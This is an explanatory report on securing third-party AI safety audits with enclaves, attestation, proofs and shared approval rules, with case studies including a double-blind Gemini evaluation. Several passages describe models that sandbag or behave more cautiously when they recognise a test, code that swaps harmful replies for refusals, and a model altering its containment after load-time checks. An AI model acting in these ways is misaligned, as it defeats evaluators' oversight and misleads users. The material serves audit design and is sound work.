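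FlashProve-Next checks sampled steps of the floating-point model that customers use, accepting small rounding differences at each step, so it doesn't need a whole-number copy of the model. At its default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Like the spot checks in *IMMACULATE*, these settings are meant to catch providers who swap models to save money. But a developer trying to pass a safety test might need to change only the few sentences that contain the harmful instructions. Lowering the limit on replaced tokens to 10% would raise the number of sampled steps from 315 to 2,073 and require about 6.6 times as much work.

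### Remote attestation

An enclave can provide evidence about a result without a mathematical proof by running the test and signing a statement that links the result to the program and the inputs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how outsiders can check such a statement.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to make a signing key. It also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can tell that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The firmware measures the core of the operating system, for example, and further layers follow up to the test program itself. In a typical design, the chip keeps a running value *m* and updates it for each layer:

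new *m* = Hash(old *m* ‖ Hash(layer))

Altering any layer changes the final value. Software that starts later can add to the chain but can't erase earlier entries. The chip signs the final value together with a one-time number from the evaluator and a public key that the enclave has just created. The evaluator can use this key to encrypt its prompts so that only that enclave can read them.

A hash is of little use unless the evaluator knows which software it identifies. Compilers often insert details such as the time or a folder name, so two people who build the same source code can get different files. Reproducible builds remove these differences, so the evaluator can read the public source, build it, and compare the hash with the one in the report. The evaluator can also leave this to someone it trusts, and one honest person who finds a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

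The lowest layers of the chip's software are closed, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them. Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that the risk is limited because every customer gets the same version and an operator can't prepare a special one for a particular victim. The evaluator can also refuse versions with known flaws. These precautions don't protect against a dishonest manufacturer, or against someone who extracts a chip's secrets and signs reports for tests that never took place.

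*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for safety benchmarks. The developer and the auditor each send encrypted files to an enclave, which runs the test and publishes the score with a signed statement containing the hashes of the model, the test code and the data. When customers later use the model, a second enclave loads it only if its hash matches the one in the statement, and signs each reply together with the score. For compressed models, the enclave can first compress the original and sign both hashes, so outsiders know that the tested copy came from the full model without retraining.

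The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared it with the same compressed model outside an enclave and an uncompressed one on a GPU.

| | Enclave | Same type of processor, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
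| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues give the overhead as 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference, but that figure matches the ordinary processor rather than the enclave. At their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the difference arises because the enclave has no GPU, and they expect an enclave with one to reduce the overhead to about five times. Even at the prototype's prices, 1,000 replies of 500 tokens each would cost only about $29, though they would take more than three days.

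The toxicity results show how variation between runs can complicate verifying a claim that a model scores below 2%. The compressed model scored 2.4% in the enclave, 2.0% outside it, and 1.7% in a third run on a larger processor. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences to random word choice. An enclave would have signed any of these scores as correctly computed, but only the 1.7% score supports the claim. The parties should therefore fix the random seed or the number of runs beforehand, so that the developer can't repeat the test until it passes.

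Attestation is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof when the enclave includes a GPU, and it can cover the floating-point model that customers use. It can also keep the prompts secret from the developer, which a proof alone cannot do. But the parties must trust that the chip's manufacturer and the machine's operator won't collude, and in the prototype Amazon was both. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from different manufacturers, which makes a score harder to forge but gives attackers more places to steal the weights or prompts.

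*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) warns that current enclaves are generally unsuited to models with several terabytes of weights and offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. An important audit would therefore be safer on a machine outside the developer's own building. A zero-knowledge proof is valid regardless of where the developer made it, so it may be worth the extra computation when neither side trusts the other's hardware.

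### What a proved score leaves open

A proof or attestation certifies the result of a particular test under a particular scoring rule. In the *Attestable Audits* experiment, the model's accuracy on MMLU was 51.4% if unreadable answers counted as wrong and 57.4% if the scorer ignored them. Either score could come with a valid signature. Safety tests leave even more room for judgement. A scoring program that looks for refusals may pass a reply that opens with an apology and then gives the dangerous instructions. The evaluator can look for such errors when it tests the program on a public model.

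The benchmark itself may be a poor guide to real use. All 1,000 prompts could be in English, for example, or be blunt requests that no determined attacker would make. The developer may also have trained on similar prompts. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. A proof would show that the answers came from such a model, but not whether it would do as well on unfamiliar questions.

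The model may also behave differently when tested. Schnabl and colleagues cite work on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, and a model could also be more cautious when a prompt resembles a safety test. The same weights would produce the careful replies in the audit and the harmful ones in use, without any intervention by the developer, so every hash would match and every equation would hold. Evaluators can make this less likely by writing prompts that look like ordinary requests. They can also examine the model's internal values for signs that it recognises a test, but that requires more access than a proved score provides.

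## Flow governance: who can authorise, change or stop a computation

Trask and colleagues consider flow governance achieved when each party with a stake in the information has a guarantee that the flow will stay within its intended use. In OpenMined's guide to its PySyft software, *Syft Code Policies*, the term also covers who can change the other four guarantees.

Those four guarantees all cover an agreed computation, but none determines who can change the agreement. Trask, Messing and colleagues give the example of an enclave whose software still accepts remote logins. The chip signs an accurate report of the software, the evaluator sends its prompts, and an administrator then logs in and changes the code. In the audit of the 2% claim, the new code might print the prompts along with the count. The output filter couldn't prevent this, because it was part of the code the administrator replaced.

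Control can also fail without any tampering. An evaluator that can approve extra runs on its own can compare the counts from those runs to learn the results for single prompts. A developer that can switch off the machine on its own can prevent a result it expects to dislike. In both cases, every completed run may still satisfy the other four guarantees.

### Dividing the powers

Control over a computation consists of several powers, which the parties can give to different people. This is one workable division for the 2% audit.

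| Power | Holder | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a test | The evaluator | A developer that wrote its own test could avoid its model's weaknesses |
| Approve the test | Developer and evaluator together | Either could otherwise approve a program that exposed the other's secret |
| Run the test | An outside host, once both have approved | Neither party can start extra runs alone |
| Receive the result | Both, at the same moment | Whoever saw it first could try to suppress it |
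| Amend the program or the rules | Both, through a fresh approval | Consent to the old code doesn't cover the new code |
| Revoke an approval | Either, until the run begins | A party may find a flaw in time, but shouldn't withdraw because it fears the score |
| Shut the machine down | The host, which must publish the time and reason | Faults and attacks need a quick response |

The power to shut down a computation is the hardest to share, because somebody has to operate the machine. In the design by Trask, Messing and colleagues, one party launches and pays for the enclave, and its only special privilege is being able to turn the enclave off. It can still use that privilege to block any result that hasn't yet left the machine. The enclave hides the running count, so a developer acting as host couldn't wait for the twentieth harmful reply and then shut it down. But the developer may have run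 similar tests itself and know that it will probably fail. An outside host has less reason to interfere. The parties can also announce each approved run in advance, so that a missing result will be noticed.

### How many have to agree

With more than two parties, authorisation need not be unanimous. A *k*-of-*n* rule lets any *k* of *n* key holders authorise an action. Any *n* − *k* + 1 holders can block it by refusing, because fewer than *k* then remain. Under a 2-of-2 rule, each side therefore has a veto. A 3-of-5 rule lets any three holders authorise or block an action, while a 4-of-5 rule requires four to authorise it but only two to block it.

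Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of being dishonest and a 10% chance of being unreachable when needed, independently of the others. The table shows how often the dishonest holders could authorise something without the honest ones, and how often absences alone would block a legitimate request.

| Rule | Needed to authorise | Needed to block | Dishonest holders can authorise | Absences block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
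| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 | 1% | 19% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring four of five holders to approve, instead of three, makes misuse about 19 times less likely and deadlock nearly ten times more likely. The better threshold depends on what the holders are authorising. A high threshold makes sense where the weights could leak, because a leak is permanent, while a test can usually wait a week.

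The assumption that the holders are independent is doubtful, however. If three of the five depend on the developer for funding, a 3-of-5 rule may give the developer full control. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the developer needs only two such holders to block every test. Holders in the same country may all receive the same court order. For smart meters, Trask and colleagues suggest giving control to groups unlikely to collude against the consumer, such as environmental or privacy organisations. Likewise, in an audit, five holders with the same funder offer less protection than two with opposed interests.

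A plain threshold also treats all holders alike. A developer would be unwise to accept this for its weights, because under a 3-of-5 rule three outsiders could approve a program that copied the model. The parties could instead require signatures from the developer and any two of the other four holders. For less dangerous decisions, they could give the developer two of six votes and require four for approval. The developer would then need two allies to approve a decision, and the other holders could overrule it only if all four agreed.

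Any party whose consent is essential can use it to extract concessions, a problem economists call hold-up. For example, after the evaluator has spent months writing prompts, the developer might refuse approval unless the evaluator drops the questions about weapons. The two sides can reduce this risk by agreeing on the scope before the expensive work begins and naming an arbiter for later disputes. If approval then required any two of the three parties (a 2-of-3 rule), either side could proceed with the arbiter's support. This would work for deciding whether a question falls within the agreed scope, but it would be a bad rule for access to the weights, because the evaluator and the arbiter could take them without the developer's consent.

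In an emergency, an evaluator may want to disclose information faster than the ordinary rules allow. Suppose the agreed output of the test is only a count, but the model gives working instructions for a nerve agent. The evaluator might want to show the reply to a government laboratory at once. An emergency power to reveal it could prevent harm, but anyone able to declare an emergency could also use that power to evade the ordinary rules.

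The cryptographer David Chaum considered a similar problem in his 1982 dissertation, *Computer Systems Established, Maintained and Trusted*. He designed networks of "vaults", protected computers that mutually suspicious groups build together. Each group can supply part of a vault and needs to trust only that part. The network can keep comprehensive records of the trustees' security-related actions, and trustees cannot abuse their power without giving advance notice.

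An audit could borrow this idea by letting four of five holders release a dangerous reply to a named laboratory, but only after the system had notified all five and waited 24 hours. Stopping a computation could require fewer holders, because a stopped test can be run again but a disclosure can't be undone. Any one holder might be able to halt the run immediately. The halt would expire after two days unless two others confirmed it, so that a single holder couldn't block the audit indefinitely.

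### Making the rule binding

The parties can write any of these rules into a contract, but several technical methods are meant to make unauthorised actions impossible.

The parties can divide the secret itself into shares and compute on those shares through MPC. Trask and colleagues call this an excellent example of flow governance, because designers can choose any group of parties to control the information, limited only by the group's computers and network. If the computation needs every share, any holder can stop it by refusing to take part. Other schemes need only *k* of the *n* shares, but then *k* dishonest holders can do far more than approve one bad test, because they can pool their shares to reconstruct the weights and use them for anything. Removing a holder is also hard, since nobody can ensure that it deletes its share. The remaining holders have to generate new shares that don't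 work with the old ones, and trust one another to delete the old set.

Splitting a key takes far fewer resources than splitting the model's weights. The developer encrypts the weights and divides only the key, which is typically 32 bytes long. Once the holders reassemble the key, however, anyone who has it and the encrypted file can copy the model. A variation avoids this risk by using the divided key only for signatures. Enough holders can jointly sign a statement such as "run this program once on this model" without assembling the key, though some machine still has to enforce the statement.

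That machine can be an enclave that runs only approved code. Its program checks the holders' signatures before doing anything, and it can apply a different threshold to each power, count the runs and enforce waiting periods. This is flexible and fast, but anyone who can update the program can change the rules. The safest arrangement therefore combines the methods, with the holders sending their pieces of the key only to an enclave whose attestation matches the program they approved. An update changes the program's hash, so the new version can't get the key unless the holders approve it too.

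### PySyft's approval cycle

PySyft lets people analyse data they are not allowed to see. In OpenMined's tutorial, a researcher called Rachel wants to study breast-cancer records held by a research centre, where Owen is responsible for the data. Owen provides mock data with the same format as the records but invented values. Rachel uses it to check that her code works, but according to OpenMined's *PySyft*, the results are meaningless for her research question.

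Rachel then submits the code as a request. OpenMined's *Requests API (.requests)* lists a request's possible states as pending, approved or denied. Owen reads the code and runs it on the mock data. If he approves the request, she can collect the result computed from the real records, as OpenMined's *Part 5* describes.

In OpenMined's *Part 4*, Owen also runs the code on the real data and gets the result before he approves the request. This order lets a hospital check that a result contains nothing private, but it could also let a developer being audited withhold unfavourable results. The developer could deny a request after seeing 31 harmful replies, then approve the next test if it found only 14.

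The version for two organisations moves approval ahead of execution. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how it worked in a 2024 trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute:

1. Each organisation put its asset on its own server, along with a mock version. A researcher from either side could use the mock versions to write a test.
2. The researcher submitted the code with policies governing its inputs, its outputs and how it would run.
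3. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code. They could also check the enclave's attestation and a shared log of everything that had happened in the project.
4. The real assets travelled to the enclave over an encrypted channel, and the approved code ran.
5. The result went only to the authorised recipient, and the enclave then deleted what remained and shut down.

Both sides had to decide whether to consent before the score was known, but it still mattered who received it. In the trial, the score went to the researcher who had started the test. In a commercial audit, that person could withhold an unwelcome result. The later design by Trask, Messing and colleagues lets the parties choose during submission whether one or both of them will receive the result.

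Writing and approving the test took most of the time, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the assets, running the test and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of the total 28 minutes and 3 seconds. A larger test would take longer to run, but its code would probably take longer to review too. At roughly 27 minutes per approval, 20 separate tests would take nine hours of every reviewer's time.

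Policies limit what an approval permits. OpenMined explains that an input policy can tie the code to one file and an output policy can restrict it to a single run. Its guide also shows how to write a policy that allows ten runs. Policies can also set limits based on a differential-privacy budget, but PySyft doesn't include these by default. The ten-run limit applies to one piece of code, so an evaluator could submit a second program that differed only by leaving out one prompt, and the reviewer would have to notice the similarity to the earlier request. Testing the code on mock data wouldn't reveal this problem or expose a program that behaved differently when it recognised the real file.

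Approving requests automatically would save time. *Syft 0.5* already allowed a data owner to approve them by hand or through a policy. But whoever writes the policy decides in advance which questions an evaluator can ask, perhaps without explaining any particular refusal.

Some evidence suggests that people find the process confusing as well as slow. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by a designer who led work on OpenMined's PyGrid platform, draws on interviews and workshops held between 2021 and 2023 with AI companies, auditors and researchers. It describes prototype screens that let non-specialists see a test's purpose, discuss it and vote. The designer found that the main difficulties were organisational, including uncertainty about how policies would apply and what the security guarantees meant. This is fairly weak evidence because the case study doesn't report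 the number of participants, but it is consistent with the timings from the trial.

Software maintenance adds to the burden. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists practical problems that academic research has largely overlooked, such as organisations updating their software at different times or having conflicting trust requirements. If every update changes a hash that the parties have approved, even a routine security fix can require another review.

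### Approving code that one side can't read

We have so far assumed that both parties can read the program before approving it. In practice, the developer's code for running the model may reveal its architecture, and the evaluator's scoring code may reveal what the evaluator is looking for. Each side then has to approve code that the other wants to hide. An outside expert could read both sides' code, but would then be another overseer with access to both sides' secrets.

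*In Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance* addresses a version of this problem in which a data owner needs to know that a secret program obeys a privacy policy. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose a solution based on redaction. They observe that a secret program is made of smaller functions, which are made of still smaller ones, until the pieces are too basic to be trade secrets. A model's design may be valuable, but at the lowest level the model multiplies and adds tables of numbers using functions from public software libraries.

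Each side therefore reveals as much of its code as it can and blacks out the rest. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an allow-list, and the enclave attests to the check. The list can include adding two tables of numbers, which happens entirely inside the machine, but not starting a server, which could send data out. If no permitted function can send data out or leave it where another program will send it out, the hidden code can't do so either. This assures the evaluator that its prompts will stay inside, without revealing how the model works. For the evaluator's hidden code, the list must also exclude functions that would reveal the developer's secrets.

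The argument depends on the list being right. Deep-learning libraries contain many functions, and some that look like arithmetic may write temporary files or load other code. The checker also has to catch indirect calls, as when a program assembles the name of a forbidden function from separate pieces of text. A short list is easier to inspect but may leave out functions that a modern model needs. When Google DeepMind tried this approach with a commercial model, some of the code remained outside the scheme (see the next section).

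Even a perfect list leaves other risks. Hidden scoring code could output the model's width disguised as a count of harmful replies, and the developer could no longer catch this by reading the program. The limit on output size would then be the main protection. Hidden code could also leak information to the host through its running time, by finishing early if a prompt mentioned chemical weapons and late if it didn't. Making every run last the same time would prevent this, but would leave some hardware idle.

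Harmless operations can also produce a dishonest result. The developer's hidden code might recognise a typical safety question and replace the model's reply with a refusal. The allow-list would allow this, because the code only needs to compare and copy numbers. To rule this out, the evaluator needs evidence that customers' requests go through the same hidden code.

### Governing a model together

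An approval rule can cover a model's whole life instead of a single test. Bluemke and colleagues describe several reasons to do this. Organisations that pool data, computers or researchers may want a say in how the resulting model makes money. The public and a company may disagree about when to release a model. A company might also share control voluntarily to show that it is complying with a law, because the outside party would then know how and when the model ran.

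Suppose three hospitals and a software company train a diagnostic model together. If decisions need approval from three of the four partners, the hospitals could license the model to an insurer over the company's objections, and any two partners could block a sale. They might require all four to agree before anyone retrained it, since retraining can change who benefits from it and whom it harms. The agreement would also have to cover models distilled from it, which don't contain the original weights and so wouldn't need the partners' keys.

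Bluemke and colleagues suggest that data owners could bargain for more than money. For example, a group might contribute data only if the developer agreed to share information about accidents and safety. For this to work, the group has to keep the data and let the developer use it only through a controlled interface, because the group has little left to bargain with once the developer has its own copy.

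The same problem limits joint control of an existing model. If a company trained the model alone and then divided the key between itself and four other organisations, those four would share control of the encrypted copy but couldn't be sure that the company had deleted the original. Joint control is much stronger if the partners train the model inside a shared system from the start, so that none of them ever holds a complete copy. For an existing model, the outside parties could instead control something the company can't keep a private copy of, such as the signing key that customers rely on to check that a reply came from the approved version. The company could still run its original model, but it couldn't sign the replies without the outside parties.

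The enclave designs of 2024 and 2026 provide some of what flow governance needs, including joint approval, shared logs and controlled release, but only for individual evaluations. Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help contain very capable models during tests. If a model altered its own weights or the software confining it, they say, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. But the hashing they describe happens as each layer of software loads, so a model that changed something in memory afterwards would trigger a halt only if another program, out of the model's reach, kept checking.

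### Who governs the governors

Shared control partly addresses the recursive oversight problem. Trask and colleagues argue that technical tools solve it by letting even small organisations audit information they can't see. Their argument is persuasive about secrecy, because adding a sixth key holder doesn't require letting another organisation read the weights. But the holders still make decisions, and somebody has to choose them, replace them and decide what happens when they misuse their position.

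Amending a rule should be at least as hard as taking the most sensitive action it controls. Suppose a test requires approval from four of five holders, but a change to the rules requires only three. Three holders could lower the test's threshold to three and then approve the test themselves. The same principle applies to replacing a holder, updating the enclave's program or adding a function to the allow-list, because any of these can have the same effect as openly changing the rules.

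If all five holders must agree to every change, one of them can prevent the others from fixing a security flaw or removing a corrupt member. The parties could allow four holders to replace the fifth after public notice, which would give outsiders time to object. They could also publish a log of the votes, so that outsiders could see who approved what without seeing the prompts or the weights.

Dividing keys among several parties can't settle who should hold them. In the 2% audit, the developer and the evaluator could share every power equally and still agree to withhold a bad result. The people who will use the model have a stake in the outcome but can't each hold a key, so somebody has to appoint a representative for them. If the developer chooses that representative, requiring a third signature adds little protection.

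## Audits designed or run on these principles

The best-documented trials of structured transparency all used OpenMined's PySyft software. In the earliest, researchers queried records that two online platforms kept on their own servers. Later trials put a model and a test together in a secure enclave, using public stand-ins for the secret assets in 2024 and a company's own model in 2026.

### The Christchurch Call audits

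On 15 March 2019, a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He broadcast the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes, and people also watched it on Twitter, YouTube and Reddit. According to *OpenMined*, an entry on the UK government's website, a New Zealand government report found that online content had helped to radicalise him. Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, responded with the Christchurch Call, under which governments, companies and other groups try to eliminate violent extremist content online. Its Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes studies how the recommendation algorithms that choose what users see next might contribute to radicalisation.

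The platforms changed between the announcement and the audits. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, a report on the OECD's AI website, names Twitter and Microsoft as the original companies, alongside the governments of the United States and New Zealand. Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined. The researchers audited LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and Dailymotion, a French video site. The audits covered none of the four platforms where people had watched the attack.

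LinkedIn provided about 70 million rows of data. According to OpenDP, the project behind the differential-privacy software, each row recorded the post at the top of one user's feed in one session. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reports that four researchers, three in the United States and one in the UK, worked on the two audits remotely. They sent their code to the platforms, which ran approved queries on their own servers and returned only the results. LinkedIn required the researchers to use differential privacy, and its data managers set the privacy budgets.

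OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* contrasts the remote queries with earlier ways of studying platforms. Researchers had used custom-built APIs, travelled to secure facilities, or worked in "clean rooms" that deleted their data and code after a fixed period. Those arrangements restricted what researchers could study, made their work hard to repeat, and exposed them to legal liability. The remote queries avoided that liability because the researchers never held the data.

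The main published finding is that LinkedIn's algorithm spread content more evenly than Dailymotion's, where the top 10% of videos received 75% of the recommendations. The researchers also examined how LinkedIn distributed job postings across industries and how different Dailymotion algorithms treated suggestive content. The comparison is hard to interpret because a few hits naturally dominate a video site, while a professional network mostly shows people posts from their own contacts. These findings provide little information about radicalisation.

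The data would also have made radicalisation hard to study. It included only the top post in each session, so it couldn't show what users saw further down or how their feeds changed after they clicked on something. Differential privacy adds another difficulty when the content is rare. Protecting a user who appears in up to 200 sessions requires adding up to 200 times as much noise to a count of sessions as protecting a single row. With ε at 1, the noise would typically be about 200. That hardly matters for a count of 3.9 million, the average for LinkedIn's 18 industry categories, but it would exceed a count of 100 sessions that began with an extremist post.

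The audits protected users from the researchers more than they protected the researchers from a dishonest platform. LinkedIn prepared the data, ran the code and decided how precise the answers could be. Researchers can't use PySyft and OpenDP to check that a company's records are complete, or that it ran a query on those records and not on a more flattering set. Of the five guarantees, the audits provided output privacy and some flow governance, though the platforms held most of the control. Input and output verification depended on the platforms' honesty.

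By 2025 at the latest, the four auditors belonged to OpenMined, the organisation whose software the audits were meant to demonstrate. OpenMined credits the audits' technical report to Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia, and Wagh and colleagues list all four under OpenMined in their own paper. Wagh and colleagues nevertheless call the auditors independent, and they may well have been independent of LinkedIn and Dailymotion.

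### A rehearsal with a public model

In 2024, OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute to rehearse an audit in which both sides have secrets to protect. GPT-2, an old and freely available language model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's secret tests. The aim was to find out whether two organisations could complete the procedure together, as five questions can't establish much about any model.

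Each organisation ran PySyft on its own small cluster of computers. The enclave was on Microsoft's Azure cloud and combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100. Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the services that checked the attestation, though Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues point out that anyone the parties trusted could have done so. Both organisations also had to change their firewall rules to let the machines communicate. This was a minor step here, but a company's security team might take weeks to approve it for a machine that stores valuable weights.

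Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues set out to assess how much the participants trusted the system, how much work it required, and how long each organisation took to get permission to take part. They published times only for the joint session, which took about 28 minutes, and not for the internal permissions, which would probably take much longer in a real audit. The joint session would likely take longer too, because the program approved in this one could at worst have leaked a model that was already public.

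Participants said the process showed them too much technical detail, and they suggested something like the lock icon that browsers show for a secure connection. An icon would save time, but users would have to trust whoever decides when it appears. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues also warned that in larger clusters, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal how a model works. NVIDIA's GPU enclaves were still in public beta. The rehearsal showed that the procedure could work, but it gave neither organisation a reason to trust it with real secrets.

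### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced that they had used an enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's commercial models. The evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, supplied the prompts, and OpenMined supplied the software. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own secret prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

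*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first such test of a proprietary, "frontier class" model. The claim to be first is fairly narrow, since the technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues mentions that MLCommons' MedPerf project had already tested encrypted medical-imaging models in the same kind of Google enclave. The August test was new in combining one organisation's commercial language model with another's secret benchmark. "Frontier class" is generous, because Google had described Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest model in its 2.5 family and had made the stable version generally available more than a year earlier.

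The enclave ran in Google's own cloud, on an Intel processor and one H100 GPU. Google sent in the model's uncompressed weights, and AVERI sent in encrypted prompts from the reserve set of MLCommons' AILuminate safety benchmark. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Once both sides had approved the code, the model answered the prompts. AVERI then decrypted the replies, and its staff graded them.

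This last step differs from the technical report's diagram of the general method, in which the enclave sends the evaluator only aggregate results. Giving AVERI the full replies let its staff catch harm that a scoring program might miss, but it revealed much more about Google's model than aggregate results would have. AVERI also graded the replies outside the enclave, so no attestation covered the grading. Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies, so it had to trust AVERI's assessment of its model.

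The table scores AVERI's evaluation against the five guarantees.

| Guarantee | What the pilot provided | What it left to trust | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The enclave hid the prompts from Google and the weights from AVERI | That Google's unreadable code wouldn't copy the prompts | Mostly met |
| Output privacy | Only AVERI could decrypt the replies | That AVERI wouldn't use the replies to learn Google's secrets | Strong for AVERI, weak for Google |
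| Input verification | The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed | That Google loaded the model it sells, and that AVERI used the agreed prompts | Not shown |
| Output verification | Attestation identified the software that produced the replies | Google's role in the attestation, and AVERI's grading | Partly met |
| Flow governance | The code ran only after both sides approved it | That Google, which ran the cloud, wouldn't interrupt the test | Mostly met |

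Input verification scores worst because Trask, Messing and colleagues describe no commitment or other check linking the weights in the enclave to the model that customers use. AVERI could have made a rough check by sending some harmless prompts to both the enclave and Google's public API and comparing the replies. The technical report also gives the benchmark's version as AIRR 1.0 in one place and AIRR 1.4 in another. This may be only a slip, but a published commitment to the prompts would have settled which ones AVERI used.

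### How much the enclave protected

Defeating an enclave should require the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer to collude, but in this pilot Google was both the cloud provider and the company under audit. Trask, Messing and colleagues also acknowledge three weaknesses, each of which would make it easier for Google to cheat without the manufacturer's help.

The parties had hoped to check all the hidden parts of Google's code against an allow-list of open-source functions. Rewriting Gemini to make this possible proved too much work, so some proprietary functions stayed in the enclave, where AVERI could neither inspect them nor check them against the list. In principle, those functions could have copied the prompts to a place where Google could read them, or replaced a harmful reply with a refusal. Google told AVERI about the problem beforehand, and AVERI accepted it.

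Outsiders also can't reproduce the enclave's operating system. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the process that produces the hashes from the code. But each build takes a private signing key as an input, so an outsider who built the same source code would get a different hash even if Google had changed nothing.

The remaining weakness is that AVERI relied on Google's services both to sign the attestation report of what the enclave was running and to verify it. If those services had approved a report for the wrong software, AVERI would have had no independent warning. In the 2024 rehearsal, companies that owned neither the model nor the test did the checking.

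Moving the enclave to another company's cloud would remove much of this conflict of interest, but the developer would then have to send its weights outside its own infrastructure. Trask, Messing and colleagues list avoiding this as one reason for double-blind evaluations. It would be easier to leave the enclave where it is and have the evaluator, or a third party it chooses, check the signatures from Intel and NVIDIA directly. Trask, Messing and colleagues say future work will revisit these security problems, but they don't give a date.

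The weaknesses matter much less if the main risk is an accident. Prompts that an evaluator sends through an ordinary API can end up in logs that somebody later adds to a training set without realising they contain test prompts. Google already offered promises not to log test prompts, but one employee's mistake could break such a promise. With the enclave, somebody at Google would have had to set out to steal the prompts. The pilot was therefore a clear improvement on a no-logging promise in protecting against carelessness, and a smaller one against a developer determined to cheat.

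The technical report also puts the loss of computing speed at less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 blog post by NVIDIA, which makes the chip. Trask, Messing and colleagues give no measurement from the pilot. Other tests of the H100 found delays of up to about 30%. Even a delay that long is too small to matter in an audit, so the weak source only slightly weakens the case for enclaves.

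### What the public learned about Gemini

The public learned nothing about how safe the model was. Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for the project's "methodology and findings", but the report contains neither safety scores nor the number of prompts AVERI used. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative results and some small-scale figures. If the developer in the worked example had used the same arrangement, its customers would have learned that somebody had tested the 2% claim, but not whether it was true.

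This was a reasonable choice for a first trial, since Google might not have volunteered if a bad score would have become public. But the pilot therefore tested the easier part of an audit. The parties didn't have to decide who could publish an embarrassing result, or what would happen if Google disputed AVERI's grading of replies that Google couldn't see. To settle such a dispute, AVERI would have to reveal some of its secret prompts or find an arbiter both sides trusted to read them.

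The technical report has 30 authors, all from organisations that took part. It lists 15 as working for Google, including Trask, who also leads OpenMined. Four are from AVERI and one is from Singapore's institute. OpenMined thanks Google for early funding. It also lists Brundage, the head of AVERI, which did the evaluation, among the people who guided PySyft, the software being tested. Brundage says AVERI took no payment for the work. MINT Research says AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

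These connections are a reason to want an outside test of the security. They don't make the report untrustworthy, and it discloses the three weaknesses without any obvious pressure to do so. But it describes no attempt, by insiders or outsiders, to steal the prompts or the weights. Until someone makes a serious attempt and fails, the main evidence that the secrets were safe is the design.

Most outside comment on the pilot has come from journalists and compilers of research news. MINT Research's account stresses that the pilot still requires trust in Google, which is a fair reading of the technical report. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) doesn't discuss the pilot but quotes independent researchers on evaluations in general. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure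 that results mean much outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, said that evaluators had not worked out how to test even the simplest AI systems effectively. Keeping the prompts secret removes one reason to doubt a score but would not solve either of these problems.

### Proposals for wider use

Laws are starting to require outside audits before anyone has settled how to carry them out securely. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. In September 2026, six American technology companies voluntarily pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according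 to NPR. According to MINT Research, Carly Tryens of AVERI argues that audit rules require security and privacy but give little guidance on how to achieve them.

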